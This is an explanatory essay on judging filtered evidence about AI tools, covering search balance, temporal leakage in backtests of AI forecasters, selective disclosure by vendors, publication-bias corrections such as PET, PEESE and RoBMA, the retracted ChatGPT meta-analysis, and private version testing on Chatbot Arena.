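| Search | New evidence | Gain of 10% or more | Smaller gain or none | Loss | Favourable so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI coding assistant raises output" | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
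| "AI coding assistant no effect on output" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 of 11 |
| "Software task completion time randomized trial" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 of 15 |
| Registries, company filings and later citations | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 of 18 |

The favourable share falls from 100% to 44%. Someone who had run only the second query would have found one favourable result in five, which is misleading in the other direction. The tally counts a brochure as much as a trial, so the 44% is not the probability that the tool will work. It does show that the results disagree, and the forecaster can look for the reason. If the large gains come mostly from short laboratory tasks and the small ones from working teams, the forecaster can ask which setting is more like the firm's.

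Searching equally hard for both answers can give weak contrary claims too much weight. Leung and Urminsky concede that broader results may expose some people to more misinformation, such as the false claims about where Barack Obama was born. This is a good objection to balancing the verdict, as an assistant does when it lists four pros and four cons regardless of the evidence, but a much weaker objection to balancing the search. A forecaster should search equally hard for evidence on both sides, then weigh each piece by its quality.

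A fair search for failures can strengthen the favourable case if it finds none. Suppose an hour's search would turn up solid evidence of failure 80% of the time if the tool doesn't work, and 30% of the time if it does. Finding none is then 70% likely if the tool works and 20% likely if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in the tool's favour. Contrary findings about AI also go out of date quickly, and a search will find many accurate reports about models that are no longer used, so the forecaster should record which version each study tested.

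### Estimating what the search missed

Two searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the forecaster and a colleague search separately for trials of AI coding tools. The forecaster finds 20 and the colleague finds 15, with 10 in common. The forecaster therefore found 10 of the colleague's 15, or two-thirds. If the forecaster also found two-thirds of all the trials that exist, there are 30 in total:

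20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different trials, so about five are still missing. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. With lists this short, the estimate is rough, and any total from 25 to about 36 is plausible.

The method assumes that a trial found in one search is no more or less likely to appear in the other. Two people who type similar words into Google will find the same prominent trials and miss the same obscure ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The worst case is evidence that neither search could reach. If companies have kept another 30 trials private, the true total is 60, but the formula still gives 30.

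The estimate can also be too high. Using two opposite queries as the captures would suggest a huge number of missing studies, because queries designed to find different things have little overlap in their results. The two searchers need to look for the same kind of study by different routes, such as Google and a database of academic papers. They also need to notice when one trial appears under two titles.

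Applying the formula separately to each kind of result can show which kind is missing. Suppose the forecaster found 12 favourable trials and the colleague 9, with 8 in common, and that they found 8 and 6 other trials, with 2 in common. Together they have found 13 favourable trials and 12 others, a nearly even split, but the formula gives totals of 13.5 and 24, so nearly all the missing trials would be ones that did not favour the tool. An overlap of two is too small to make the 24 reliable, but the estimate is a good reason to keep looking for unfavourable results.

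### Testing forecasts on past questions

A forecaster can't check whether this way of searching leads to good forecasts by using a live search engine on questions that have already been settled and scoring the results, even if the search is limited to pages from before the answers were known. This test is quick, and developers of AI forecasting systems often use it.

For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Google searches on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly hinted at the answer, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had changed since their publication date, such as a missile database from 2017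 that listed launches up to 2023. Others had recent headlines in a sidebar or displayed the wrong date. A few revealed the answer by what they left out, as when a search on a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024 returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

El Lahib and colleagues had an AI model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free pages, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 0.11 with the leaking pages. Someone who saw only the 0.11 would think the model was a skilled forecaster. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average distortion would be smaller.

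Later knowledge affects search rankings even after the leaking pages are removed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "wuhan", limited to results from before December 2018, prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question is already settled, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found similar giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set.

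An AI model may also have learned the outcome from its training data. Telling it to ignore this knowledge doesn't help, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. People have similar trouble ignoring an outcome they already know.

Tests on past questions are more trustworthy if they use copies of web pages saved at the time, include only questions that would have been settled by the test date whatever the answer, and use a model released before the outcome. The data may also need to come from a copy saved at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002 and that many databases no longer show the original figures. The surest test is to forecast questions that are still open and wait for the answers. This can be quick if the questions are small, such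 as whether the firm's developers will finish more tasks next month than they did this month.

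## How far a favourable report should move a forecast

A forecaster should update on the fact that a source reported a result, given how that source chooses what to report, and not just on the result. The forecaster still multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the odds form of Bayes' rule, but calculates that ratio from the chances of seeing the report rather than the chances of the trial succeeding. A favourable trial may be good evidence on its own, but a vendor's report of one is almost no evidence that the tool works if the vendor had forty trials to choose from, because it will have a favourable one to show whether or not the tool works.

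### Five favourable reports

Suppose a forecaster gives a coding tool a 30% chance of producing a large gain, or odds of 3:7. Each trial comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the tool produces a large gain and 0.4 if it doesn't. A favourable trial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and an unfavourable trial 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The vendor's website shows five favourable trials and no others.

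If those are all the trials anyone ran, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The odds rise to 96:7, and the forecast is 93%.

Now suppose the vendor ran ten trials and published every success. The other five must have failed, so the ratio is 32 × (1/3)⁵ = 0.13, and the forecast falls to 5%. The five favourable reports lower the forecast because a good tool would have about eight successes in ten trials and a poor one about four, and five is much closer to four.

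If the vendor ran trials until it had five successes and never disclosed how many trials it took, it could have produced the same web page for any tool. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the forecast stays at 30%.

In a milder kind of selection, the vendor runs ten trials but has room on its web page for only five, and it shows five successes if it has at least that many. A good tool would get at least five successes 99% of the time and a poor one 37% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2.7.

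| How the vendor chose what to publish | Likelihood ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ran five trials and published all of them | 32 | 93% |
| Ran ten and showed five of the successes | 2.7 | 54% |
| Kept going until five succeeded | 1 | 30% |
| Ran ten and published every success | 0.13 | 5% |

Forecasters seldom know how many trials a vendor ran, so they need to consider a range of possible numbers. Suppose a vendor reports five successes, publishes every success it gets, and seems equally likely to have run any number of trials from five to ten. For each number of trials, the forecaster calculates the chance of getting exactly five successes if the tool is good, and again if it is poor.

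| Trials run | Chance of five successes, good tool | Chance of five successes, poor tool | Forecast if the number were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1% | 93% |
| 6 | 39% | 4% | 82% |
| 7 | 28% | 8% | 60% |
| 8 | 15% | 12% | 34% |
| 9 | 7% | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | 21% | 10% | |

The two averages give a ratio of 2.0 and a forecast of 46%. The five reports together provide as much evidence as one trial from a source that publishes everything. Averaging the last column instead would give 48%, but that ignores the evidence that five successes give about the number of trials. The error is small here but can be large.

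The answer depends heavily on the guesses. If any number from five to fifteen is equally likely, the forecast drops to 24%, which is below where it started. An hour spent finding out how many customers ran pilots may therefore be more useful than an hour rereading the five reports. The 0.4 may also be too low. If the vendor picks the tasks and the comparison group, a poor tool might succeed 60% of the time, and then even five successes in five trials bring the forecast to only 64%.

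Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on filtered evidence makes the same point with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they chose those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If they reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%. The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to show an empty room. Switching to the remaining door is right if the host always opens an empty one, but wrong if the host does so only when the contestant has already picked the prize.

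The rule also applies to critics' reports. If a critic lists five failed pilots, and these are the only failures among fifty similar pilots, then the other 45 succeeded. The list is then strong evidence in the tool's favour, even though the five stories look damning on their own.

### Why silence should give a seller away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who may hide data about a product but can't misreport it, and a buyer who can tell when data is missing. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

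Suppose AI tools raise output by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, each equally often, and every vendor knows its own figure. If buyers assumed that silent vendors' tools gave the average gain of 10%, the vendors at 15% and 20% would publish. The remaining vendors would then average 5%, so those at 10% would publish too. That would lower the average of the rest to 2.5%, so those at 5% would also publish. Only vendors with no gain would stay silent, so buyers would know that silence means no gain.

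Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he won't give a vaguer report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the estimates can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. Since they are never too low, every estimate must equal the one full disclosure would have produced.

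A forecaster can be sceptical of vendors' reports in this way without ignoring them. Milgrom's game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, makes only uninformative ones. Milgrom rejects it because a sensible buyer wouldn't ignore precise, relevant information. A forecaster who ignores everything vendors publish is behaving like the buyer in that equilibrium, and if all buyers did the same, vendors would have no reason to publish anything precise.

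The argument depends on conditions that AI claims often fail to meet, most importantly that buyers can check whether a vendor has reported everything it knows. Nobody outside an AI company can check that for its private pilots. Suppose the gains from vendors' tools are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and half of all vendors have never measured theirs. A vendor with a bad result can then pass for one with no result. Buyers who reason correctly will expect a gain of about 8.3% from a silent vendor, and every vendor whose trial found less than that will keep quiet. Buyers' estimates will be right on average, but buyers won't be able to tell the tools that did badly in trials from the untested ones.

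Milgrom also assumes that disclosing a result has no downside. An AI company may have innocent reasons to hold one back, such as protecting a trade secret, so its silence is weaker evidence that the result was unfavourable.

In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This is a sensible way to read an AI company's launch page. If the page lists eight of the hundred benchmarks the company could have chosen, the weakest of the eight results is a rough upper bound on the other 92.

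Full disclosure may not be enough, because the seller may also design the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* gives the example of a prosecutor who must by law report the full outcome of an investigation but can choose what to investigate. The judge starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. An incriminating result is then 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, which raises the judge's belief from 30% to 50%. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation but still convicts 60% of defendants, when only 30% are guilty. A vendor whose tool is given a 30% chance of working could design a trial in the same way and publish the result whatever it was. Even when every result is published, the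 forecaster therefore needs to ask how easily a poor tool could have passed.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a well-informed, sophisticated decision maker may not need competition between interested parties to learn what they hide. Competition isn't generally enough to protect a naive decision maker, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Rival AI vendors have opposing interests in whose tool buyers prefer, but they all gain if buyers believe that AI tools work. Their competing claims are therefore more useful for ranking tools than for forecasting whether any of them will raise output.

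Adding sources can leave the audience worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each party may reveal less when others are also revealing. When hiding or faking evidence is burdensome instead, one party's openness encourages the others to be open.

### Knowing about selection is not enough

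The theory also assumes that buyers think about what they haven't seen, and in experiments many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) set up a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and held back bad news. They decided how much to hold back based on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information, unless the receivers got repeated feedback.

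Telling people that they are seeing only one side doesn't seem to help much. In the mock-jury experiments, students leaned towards the side they had read even though Brenner and colleagues had reminded them repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors knew more. The arguments contained no facts beyond the background summary that every student had, so the other side's argument was easy to guess. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, students who heard only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.6 out of 20 votes for the plaintiff, and those who heard only the defendant's side predicted 7.7. Students leaned most when both sides had strong and equally persuasive cases.

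In the rating exercise that narrowed the gap, students rated the missing side only slightly below the one they had read, so they seem to have overlooked it rather than underrated it. Most also said they would feel more confident after seeing both sides, but in the earlier experiments, people who saw both sides were less confident.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used numbers instead of legal arguments. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. It added others only if there were fewer than three on that side. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

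In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two other numbers stayed hidden. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100 and would average about 70. The best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130, and the mean answer was 119. In a control group, the computer displayed each hidden number as a 70 or a 130, which gave participants no extra information, and the mean answer was 110.

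The middling average combines two kinds of people. Across the main versions of the experiment, 60% of participants usually gave answers that matched either the correct calculation or complete neglect of the hidden numbers. When Enke asked directly, almost 80% could give the right average for a set of numbers all above or all below 100, so difficult arithmetic didn't cause the neglect. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the neglect by about half. Harder calculations increased it, apparently because they took attention away from the missing numbers. Six practice tasks with feedback made no difference, although Jin and colleagues found that repeated feedback helped. People who forecast AI usually get much less feedback than participants in either study did.

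These are laboratory tasks with known rules, and the size of the effect in real forecasting is uncertain. But the control group's results suggest that writing down the missing reports is an easy remedy. The forecaster can add a row to the source table for "trials the vendor ran and did not publish", with a guess at how many there were and how they came out. It is best to do this before any arithmetic.

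### Several reports of one trial

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each report adds new evidence. Suppose the vendor published everything, but three of the five favourable reports describe the same trial. The five reports then cover only three trials, so the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the forecast is 77% rather than 93%. If all five describe one trial, the ratio is 2 and the forecast is 46%.

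Enke links selection neglect to a wider habit of averaging whatever information is in front of us. Enke and the economist Florian Zimmermann have also studied correlation neglect, the error of treating related reports as independent.

When two reports partly overlap, the correct ratio for the second is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, with both chances calculated given the first report. A news article that retells a trial would appear about as often either way, so its ratio is close to 1, though it may still confirm that the trial took place. If the same team repeats a successful trial with the same developers and tasks, it might succeed again 90% of the time if the tool is good and 75% of the time if it is poor, because anything that favoured the tool in the first trial is still present. The second success then has a ratio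 of 1.2 instead of 2, and the two trials together bring the forecast to 51%, compared with 63% for two independent successes.

Expert opinions can also draw on the same evidence. If four analysts all rely on one company's benchmark results, their agreement is mainly evidence that they used the same source. The forecaster can ask each analyst what they would believe without those results.

A forecaster can also discount for the same bias twice. Suppose the 30% starting point comes from earlier tools that vendors also advertised with five favourable trials. That base rate already accounts for selective advertising, because the tools that failed had favourable reports too. Lowering the forecast again for vendor bias would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns of a similar error, in which people dismiss any unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a debate well has probably already seen the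 best evidence for their own side. They can't assume that a one-sided opponent is hiding more of it, so the opponent's facts should still affect their view.

### When discounting goes too far

Praise from a source that would praise any tool should not change the forecast. Many people treat such praise as a bad sign, but this is justified only if the source has produced less good news than we would expect if the claim were true, as with the vendor who had five successes to publish from ten trials.

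The best argument for listening to insiders is that they know things outsiders don't. Staff at an AI company may have used a model months before its release. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke publicly about AI and the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, outsiders could not see what unpublished work, if any, his statement was based on. But private knowledge helps the forecaster only if it changes what the insider says. If an executive would announce that a breakthrough is close 90% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5, and the announcement raises a 30% forecast to 39%. A cautious researcher might say the same thing 30% of the time when it is true and 3% of the time when it isn't. That ratio is 10, and the forecast rises to 81%, even though the two may know the same amount and own the same shares. A forecaster should therefore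 ask how often this person would have made the statement if the private results had been disappointing. The person's earlier predictions are the best guide. If there are none, a ratio between 1 and 2 is a reasonable starting point for routine optimism.

Some claims are also expensive to fake. Suppose the coding tool's vendor charges nothing unless the customer measures a rise in output of at least 10%. If 80% of vendors with good tools would accept those terms and only 10% of vendors with poor ones would, the offer has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the forecast from 30% to 77%. A lavish launch event costs the same whether or not the tool works, so it shows mainly that the vendor has money. The forecaster should therefore count only costs that arise because a claim is false, and check that the vendor would really have to pay them, which is doubtful if the vendor decides what counts as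 a gain.

The hardest argument to assess is that a lack of sceptical literature may mean the claim is true, just as a thorough search that finds no failures counts in a tool's favour. Another of Yudkowsky's posts, quoted in Econlib (2007), explains that failing to observe something is strong evidence against it only if it would probably have left signs. Gaps in the fossil record, for instance, are weak evidence against evolution because fossils seldom form.

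The absence of negative studies is stronger evidence that an AI tool is good when critics have had more time and were free to publish. A month after launch, a careful negative study might exist 5% of the time if the tool is poor and 2% of the time if it is good. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, and barely moves the forecast. After two years and hundreds of customers, those chances might be 70% and 20%. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or 2.7, and raises a 30% forecast that the tool is good to 53%.

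Before treating the absence of sceptics as good news, the forecaster should identify who would have published a failure and check that they had access to the tool, enough time to test it and some reason to write about it. If the customers' contracts forbid them to publish test results, their silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If a well-funded rival has spent a year looking for faults and found only trivial ones, the vendor's claim deserves more belief than the vendor's own five reports alone would justify.

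## Correcting for unpublished and selectively reported results

A vendor can leave out its failed trials, and a whole research field can do the same unintentionally. Researchers are less likely to write up a study that found no clear effect, and journals are less likely to publish one. Because of this publication bias, a meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one average, can give a precise estimate that is wrong. Statisticians have several methods for estimating what the average would have been if every study had been published. These methods make different assumptions, and for AI their estimates sometimes differ enough to change a firm's decision.

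### How selection inflates an average

Suppose an AI tutor raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it by each comparing 50 students who use it with 50 who don't. With groups this small, each team's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.2. An estimate normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a team needs an estimate of 0.39 or more. About one team in six gets an estimate that high by chance. If only those teams publish, the average published effect is 0.50, two and a half times the true effect.

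If the tutor did nothing, only one team in 40 would find a significant gain, but the published average would still be 0.47. Someone who reads only small, significant studies therefore sees almost the same number whether or not the tutor works. Large studies are much less misleading. With 800 students in each group, the standard error is 0.05, nearly every team gets a significant result, and the published average is 0.20. Most of the corrections use this difference between small and large studies.

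### The main corrections

Take four invented studies with effects of 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65 and standard errors of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. All four are significant, and the smaller studies found the larger effects. Their plain mean is 0.375. Meta-analysts usually give precise studies more weight, in proportion to 1 divided by the squared standard error. The largest study then gets 75% of the weight, and the mean falls to 0.19:

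(400 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.45 + 11 × 0.65) / 536 = 0.19

The more common random-effects method assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. It weights the studies more evenly, so small studies count for more, and it gives 0.25 here.

A funnel plot is a chart of each study's effect against its standard error. If no studies are missing, large studies cluster near the average and small ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. In the toy case, the small studies are all on the high side. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by using a regression to see whether effects rise with the standard error. Here they rise by 0.2 for every extra 0.1 of standard error, which would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.02). Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, warn that funnel plots are unreliable, that Egger's test often misses real bias, and that small studies can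 have larger effects for reasons other than bias.

Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the funnel's symmetry. It sets aside the most extreme small studies, finds the centre of the rest, then puts the extreme ones back along with an invented mirror image of each. In the toy case, it estimates that two studies are missing, adds them at −0.11 and −0.31, and lowers the average to 0.17.

The regression behind Egger's test can also produce a corrected estimate. The toy effects lie exactly on a line:

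effect = 0.05 + 2 × standard error

A study of unlimited size would have a standard error of zero, so the line predicts that it would find an effect of 0.05. This is the precision-effect test, or PET. A variant called PEESE uses the squared standard error instead, because large studies of a real effect nearly always get published, so the bias should be close to zero among them and rise steeply among small ones. PEESE gives 0.14. Researchers usually run PET first and switch to PEESE if the PET estimate is reliably different from zero. In the toy case, the 95% interval for PET includes zero, running from about −0.10 to 0.20, so they would report 0.05. If the interval had just excluded zero, they would have reported the PEESE estimate, which is nearly three times as large.

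| Method | Estimate from the four toy studies |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.375 |
| Random-effects mean | 0.25 |
| Precision-weighted mean | 0.19 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.17 |
| PEESE | 0.14 |
| PET | 0.05 |

Selection models estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published. Suppose 20 studies in a literature just reach significance and five just miss it. Without selection, the two counts should be about equal, so results that just miss seem to be published only a quarter as often. The model then counts each published miss as roughly four studies and recalculates the average. The main advantage of this method is that real differences between small and large studies would not easily explain a sudden drop at the significance threshold. However, the method needs many studies and would be useless with only four.

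Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) averages the estimates of many models instead of relying on one method, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. The models differ in whether they include a real effect, whether they include variation between studies, and how they represent publication bias. The bias models include six selection models, PET and PEESE. RoBMA also produces Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing models. A Bayes factor of 3 for bias would raise a forecaster's probability that the literature is biased from 50% to 75%.

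Bartoš and Schimmack reanalysed a meta-analysis of 37 trials, which had found that comparing people with others changes their behaviour by 0.17 standard deviations. Egger's test was not significant, and the meta-analysts thought publication bias unlikely. Their RoBMA analysis gave overwhelming evidence of bias, with a Bayes factor of 597, and a corrected effect of −0.01. RoBMA doesn't shrink every effect this much. It moved the average only from 0.44 to 0.42 for a set of 55 estimates of how the framing of a choice affects decisions, which came from a replication project that guaranteed publication. It can also raise false alarms. Of 27 other sets of results from the same project, three showed moderate evidence of publication bias, even though there couldn't have been any.

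František Bartoš helped write the RoBMA software and has applied it to much of the literature discussed here, so his standing depends partly on whether people find such corrections useful. But the software is public, so the corrections are easy to check. In *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects*, Bartoš and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a collection of psychology meta-analyses and judged that more than half notably overestimated the effect size. A forecaster can use that share as a rough base rate for how often an uncorrected average is notably too high.

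### ChatGPT and learning

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 81% of students who didn't use it. They reported smaller gains in how students perceived their learning (0.456) and in higher-order thinking (0.457). Companies that sell classroom software promoted the paper, and other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

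Wang and Fan judged publication bias a minor worry, relying on funnel plots and the "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished null results that would make the average effect non-significant. A large fail-safe N is weak reassurance because the average can remain significant and still be twice the true effect.

Six days after the paper appeared, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues, 2025) reported that all three effects shrank greatly after adjustment for publication bias. Bartoš and Schimmack later gave detailed figures for the 42 trials that measured learning performance. Adjusting with RoBMA reduced the average effect from 0.87 to 0.38, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.94. The results showed no strong sign of a gap just below the significance threshold, but they did show a gap just below zero, suggesting that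 studies in which ChatGPT did harm were missing. The RoBMA estimate was about 14 missing studies, though the number could be anywhere from 0 to 58.

The title of the first reanalysis is a little too strong. In the later figures, the Bayes factor for a real effect on performance is 2.02, which would raise a 50% belief to 67%. The Bayes factor for publication bias is 3.19, which is also modest. ChatGPT probably helped in these trials, but they don't provide a precise estimate of how much.

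The variation between trials matters more to a forecaster than the average. The RoBMA estimate of the standard deviation of the true effects is 0.75. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.38, about 95% of them lie between −1.1 and 1.9, and ChatGPT makes learning worse in roughly three settings out of ten. A school deciding whether to buy ChatGPT would learn little from the average alone, even if the average were exactly right.

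The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta‑analysis", according to the editor's retraction notice, not because of publication bias. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, had found many errors in how Wang and Fan extracted and analysed the data. They had asked for a retraction after two weeks of unproductive correspondence with Wang and Fan. Plagiarism Today reports that, among other problems, Wang and Fan had included a retracted study, mislabelled several others, and failed to weight the studies properly. Their own chart of the results implied an average of about 0.5, not 0.867. The retraction notice, which De Martin (2026) reposted as *Retraction Note*, adds that the authors did not respond to correspondence about the retraction.

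These errors also weaken the reanalysis. A correction for publication bias takes the published effects as given, so it can't detect a miscopied number or a miscategorized study, and it can't repair a bad comparison. In *Color Me Confounded*, Alyssa Lawson and colleagues checked the studies behind two ChatGPT meta-analyses, including Wang and Fan's. In most of those studies, students with and without ChatGPT had not received comparable teaching, so the gains may have come from the lessons rather than the chatbot.

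In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues then went beyond a single paper and analyzed 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, most of which had reported significant gains. The corrected average effect is 0.196, about a third of the uncorrected one. The 95% interval for the corrected average runs from 0.000 to 0.323. The prediction interval, which describes where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, runs from −1.521 to 1.908. If effects follow a bell curve, a new use of AI in teaching has only about a 59% chance of a positive effect. Bartoš and colleagues looked for subgroups with consistent benefits and found none.

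Pooling more meta-analyses doesn't help if most of them share the same faults. Patrick O'Neill audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious problems in every one. None had assessed publication bias adequately, according to Ben Williamson in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. Williamson, a long-standing critic of this research, calls the whole evidence base "contaminated". That goes too far, because the literature includes some careful trials. Still, O'Neill's audit, Lawson's comparison and the data errors in Wang and Fan's paper are all reasons for doubt that don't depend on RoBMA.

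Correction makes much less difference in at least one part of the field. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld et al., 2026) reviews studies of generative AI in mathematics teaching and is updated every two months. The November 2026 version pools 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average gain of 0.52, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72. RoBMA lowers this only to 0.50. The Bayes factor for publication bias is 0.36, which is weak evidence against bias and would reduce a 50% suspicion of it to 26%. But the corrected interval extends down to 0.00, so a reader who already suspected bias still has reason to be cautious about the size of the gain.

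The larger effect in mathematics is consistent with the small one across all subjects. A subject can have a strong positive effect even when the average across the literature is near zero, and the wide prediction interval suggests that some do. Someone forecasting the effect of a mathematics tutor should start with the mathematics review and treat the broader average as a warning about how often this kind of research overstates effects.

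### AI at work

Two checks for publication bias gave conflicting results for the coding-assistant studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, whose average gain of 0.33 came mostly from laboratories. Egger's test found strong evidence of a lopsided funnel plot (z = 4.52), but trim-and-fill found no missing studies. Maier and colleagues suggest that the lopsidedness may reflect real differences between settings. This is plausible because laboratory experiments tend to be small and to use short, self-contained tasks, while developers in firms work with old code and have colleagues to consult. Such differences would make the funnel lopsided even if every team had published.

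However, trim-and-fill can't rule out publication bias, because it works poorly when true effects vary a lot, as they do here. Based on the published variance, a rough prediction interval for a new study is −0.6 to 1.3. A few studies also have a large influence on the average, which ranges from 0.24 to 0.38 when studies are dropped one at a time.

For the software firm that wants a 10% gain, using studies from the right setting matters more than choosing the right correction. The average inside companies, 0.19, is more relevant to the firm than the overall figure, though it comes from only three studies.

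Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 45 papers on AI and work, from coding to customer support. Twenty of the abstracts gave a percentage gain, and these averaged about 33%. Across all 1,161 estimates that Coupé and Wu could convert to percentages, the mean was 26% and the median 15%. Someone who reads only the abstracts therefore gets a figure about twice the median estimate, even before accounting for unpublished studies.

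Coupé and Wu's preferred estimate, which allows for several results coming from the same study, is 16.7%. PET lowers it to 7.4%. Because that estimate is reliably above zero, they followed convention and switched to PEESE, which gave 16.7% again. They conclude that publication bias isn't a major factor, which seems too confident. In the PET regression, less precise estimates were clearly larger, and PET fitted the data better than PEESE on the measure Coupé and Wu had used to choose between other models. The firm's threshold of 10% lies between the two estimates, so its decision could depend on whether the regression uses the standard error or its square. A forecaster is better off treating both 7% and 17% as plausible than picking one.

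These percentages also describe single tasks. If developers spend 40% of their time on work the assistant speeds up, a 17% gain on that work raises their total output by only about 6%. Coupé and Wu similarly warn against inferring that firms will need 17% fewer workers. Their figures also combine speed with quality. The estimated gain was about 22% for measures of quantity and 8% for measures of quality, and the 8% was not reliably above zero.

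### Picking the best of several results

AI developers can select results before a study exists. For example, a company might train ten versions of a model, test them all and publish only the best score, leaving the other nine results unpublished.

Suppose the ten versions are equally good and each test score has chance error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true level on average, so the published score will be about 3 points too high. This excess grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching 4 points for 27 versions and 4.5 for 50. It is also proportional to the size of the chance error, so the published score will be inflated much more on a short or erratic test than on a long one.

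If the versions differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten will then score about 4.4 points above the group's average. Half of that lead is ability and half is luck, so the score is about 2.2 points too high, but the company has still found a model about 2.2 points better than the average version.

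This distinction is central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. No academic laboratory tested private versions during the period studied. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which is equivalent to winning about 57% of the votes instead of 50%.

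"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test of submitting several versions of a model to the real Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

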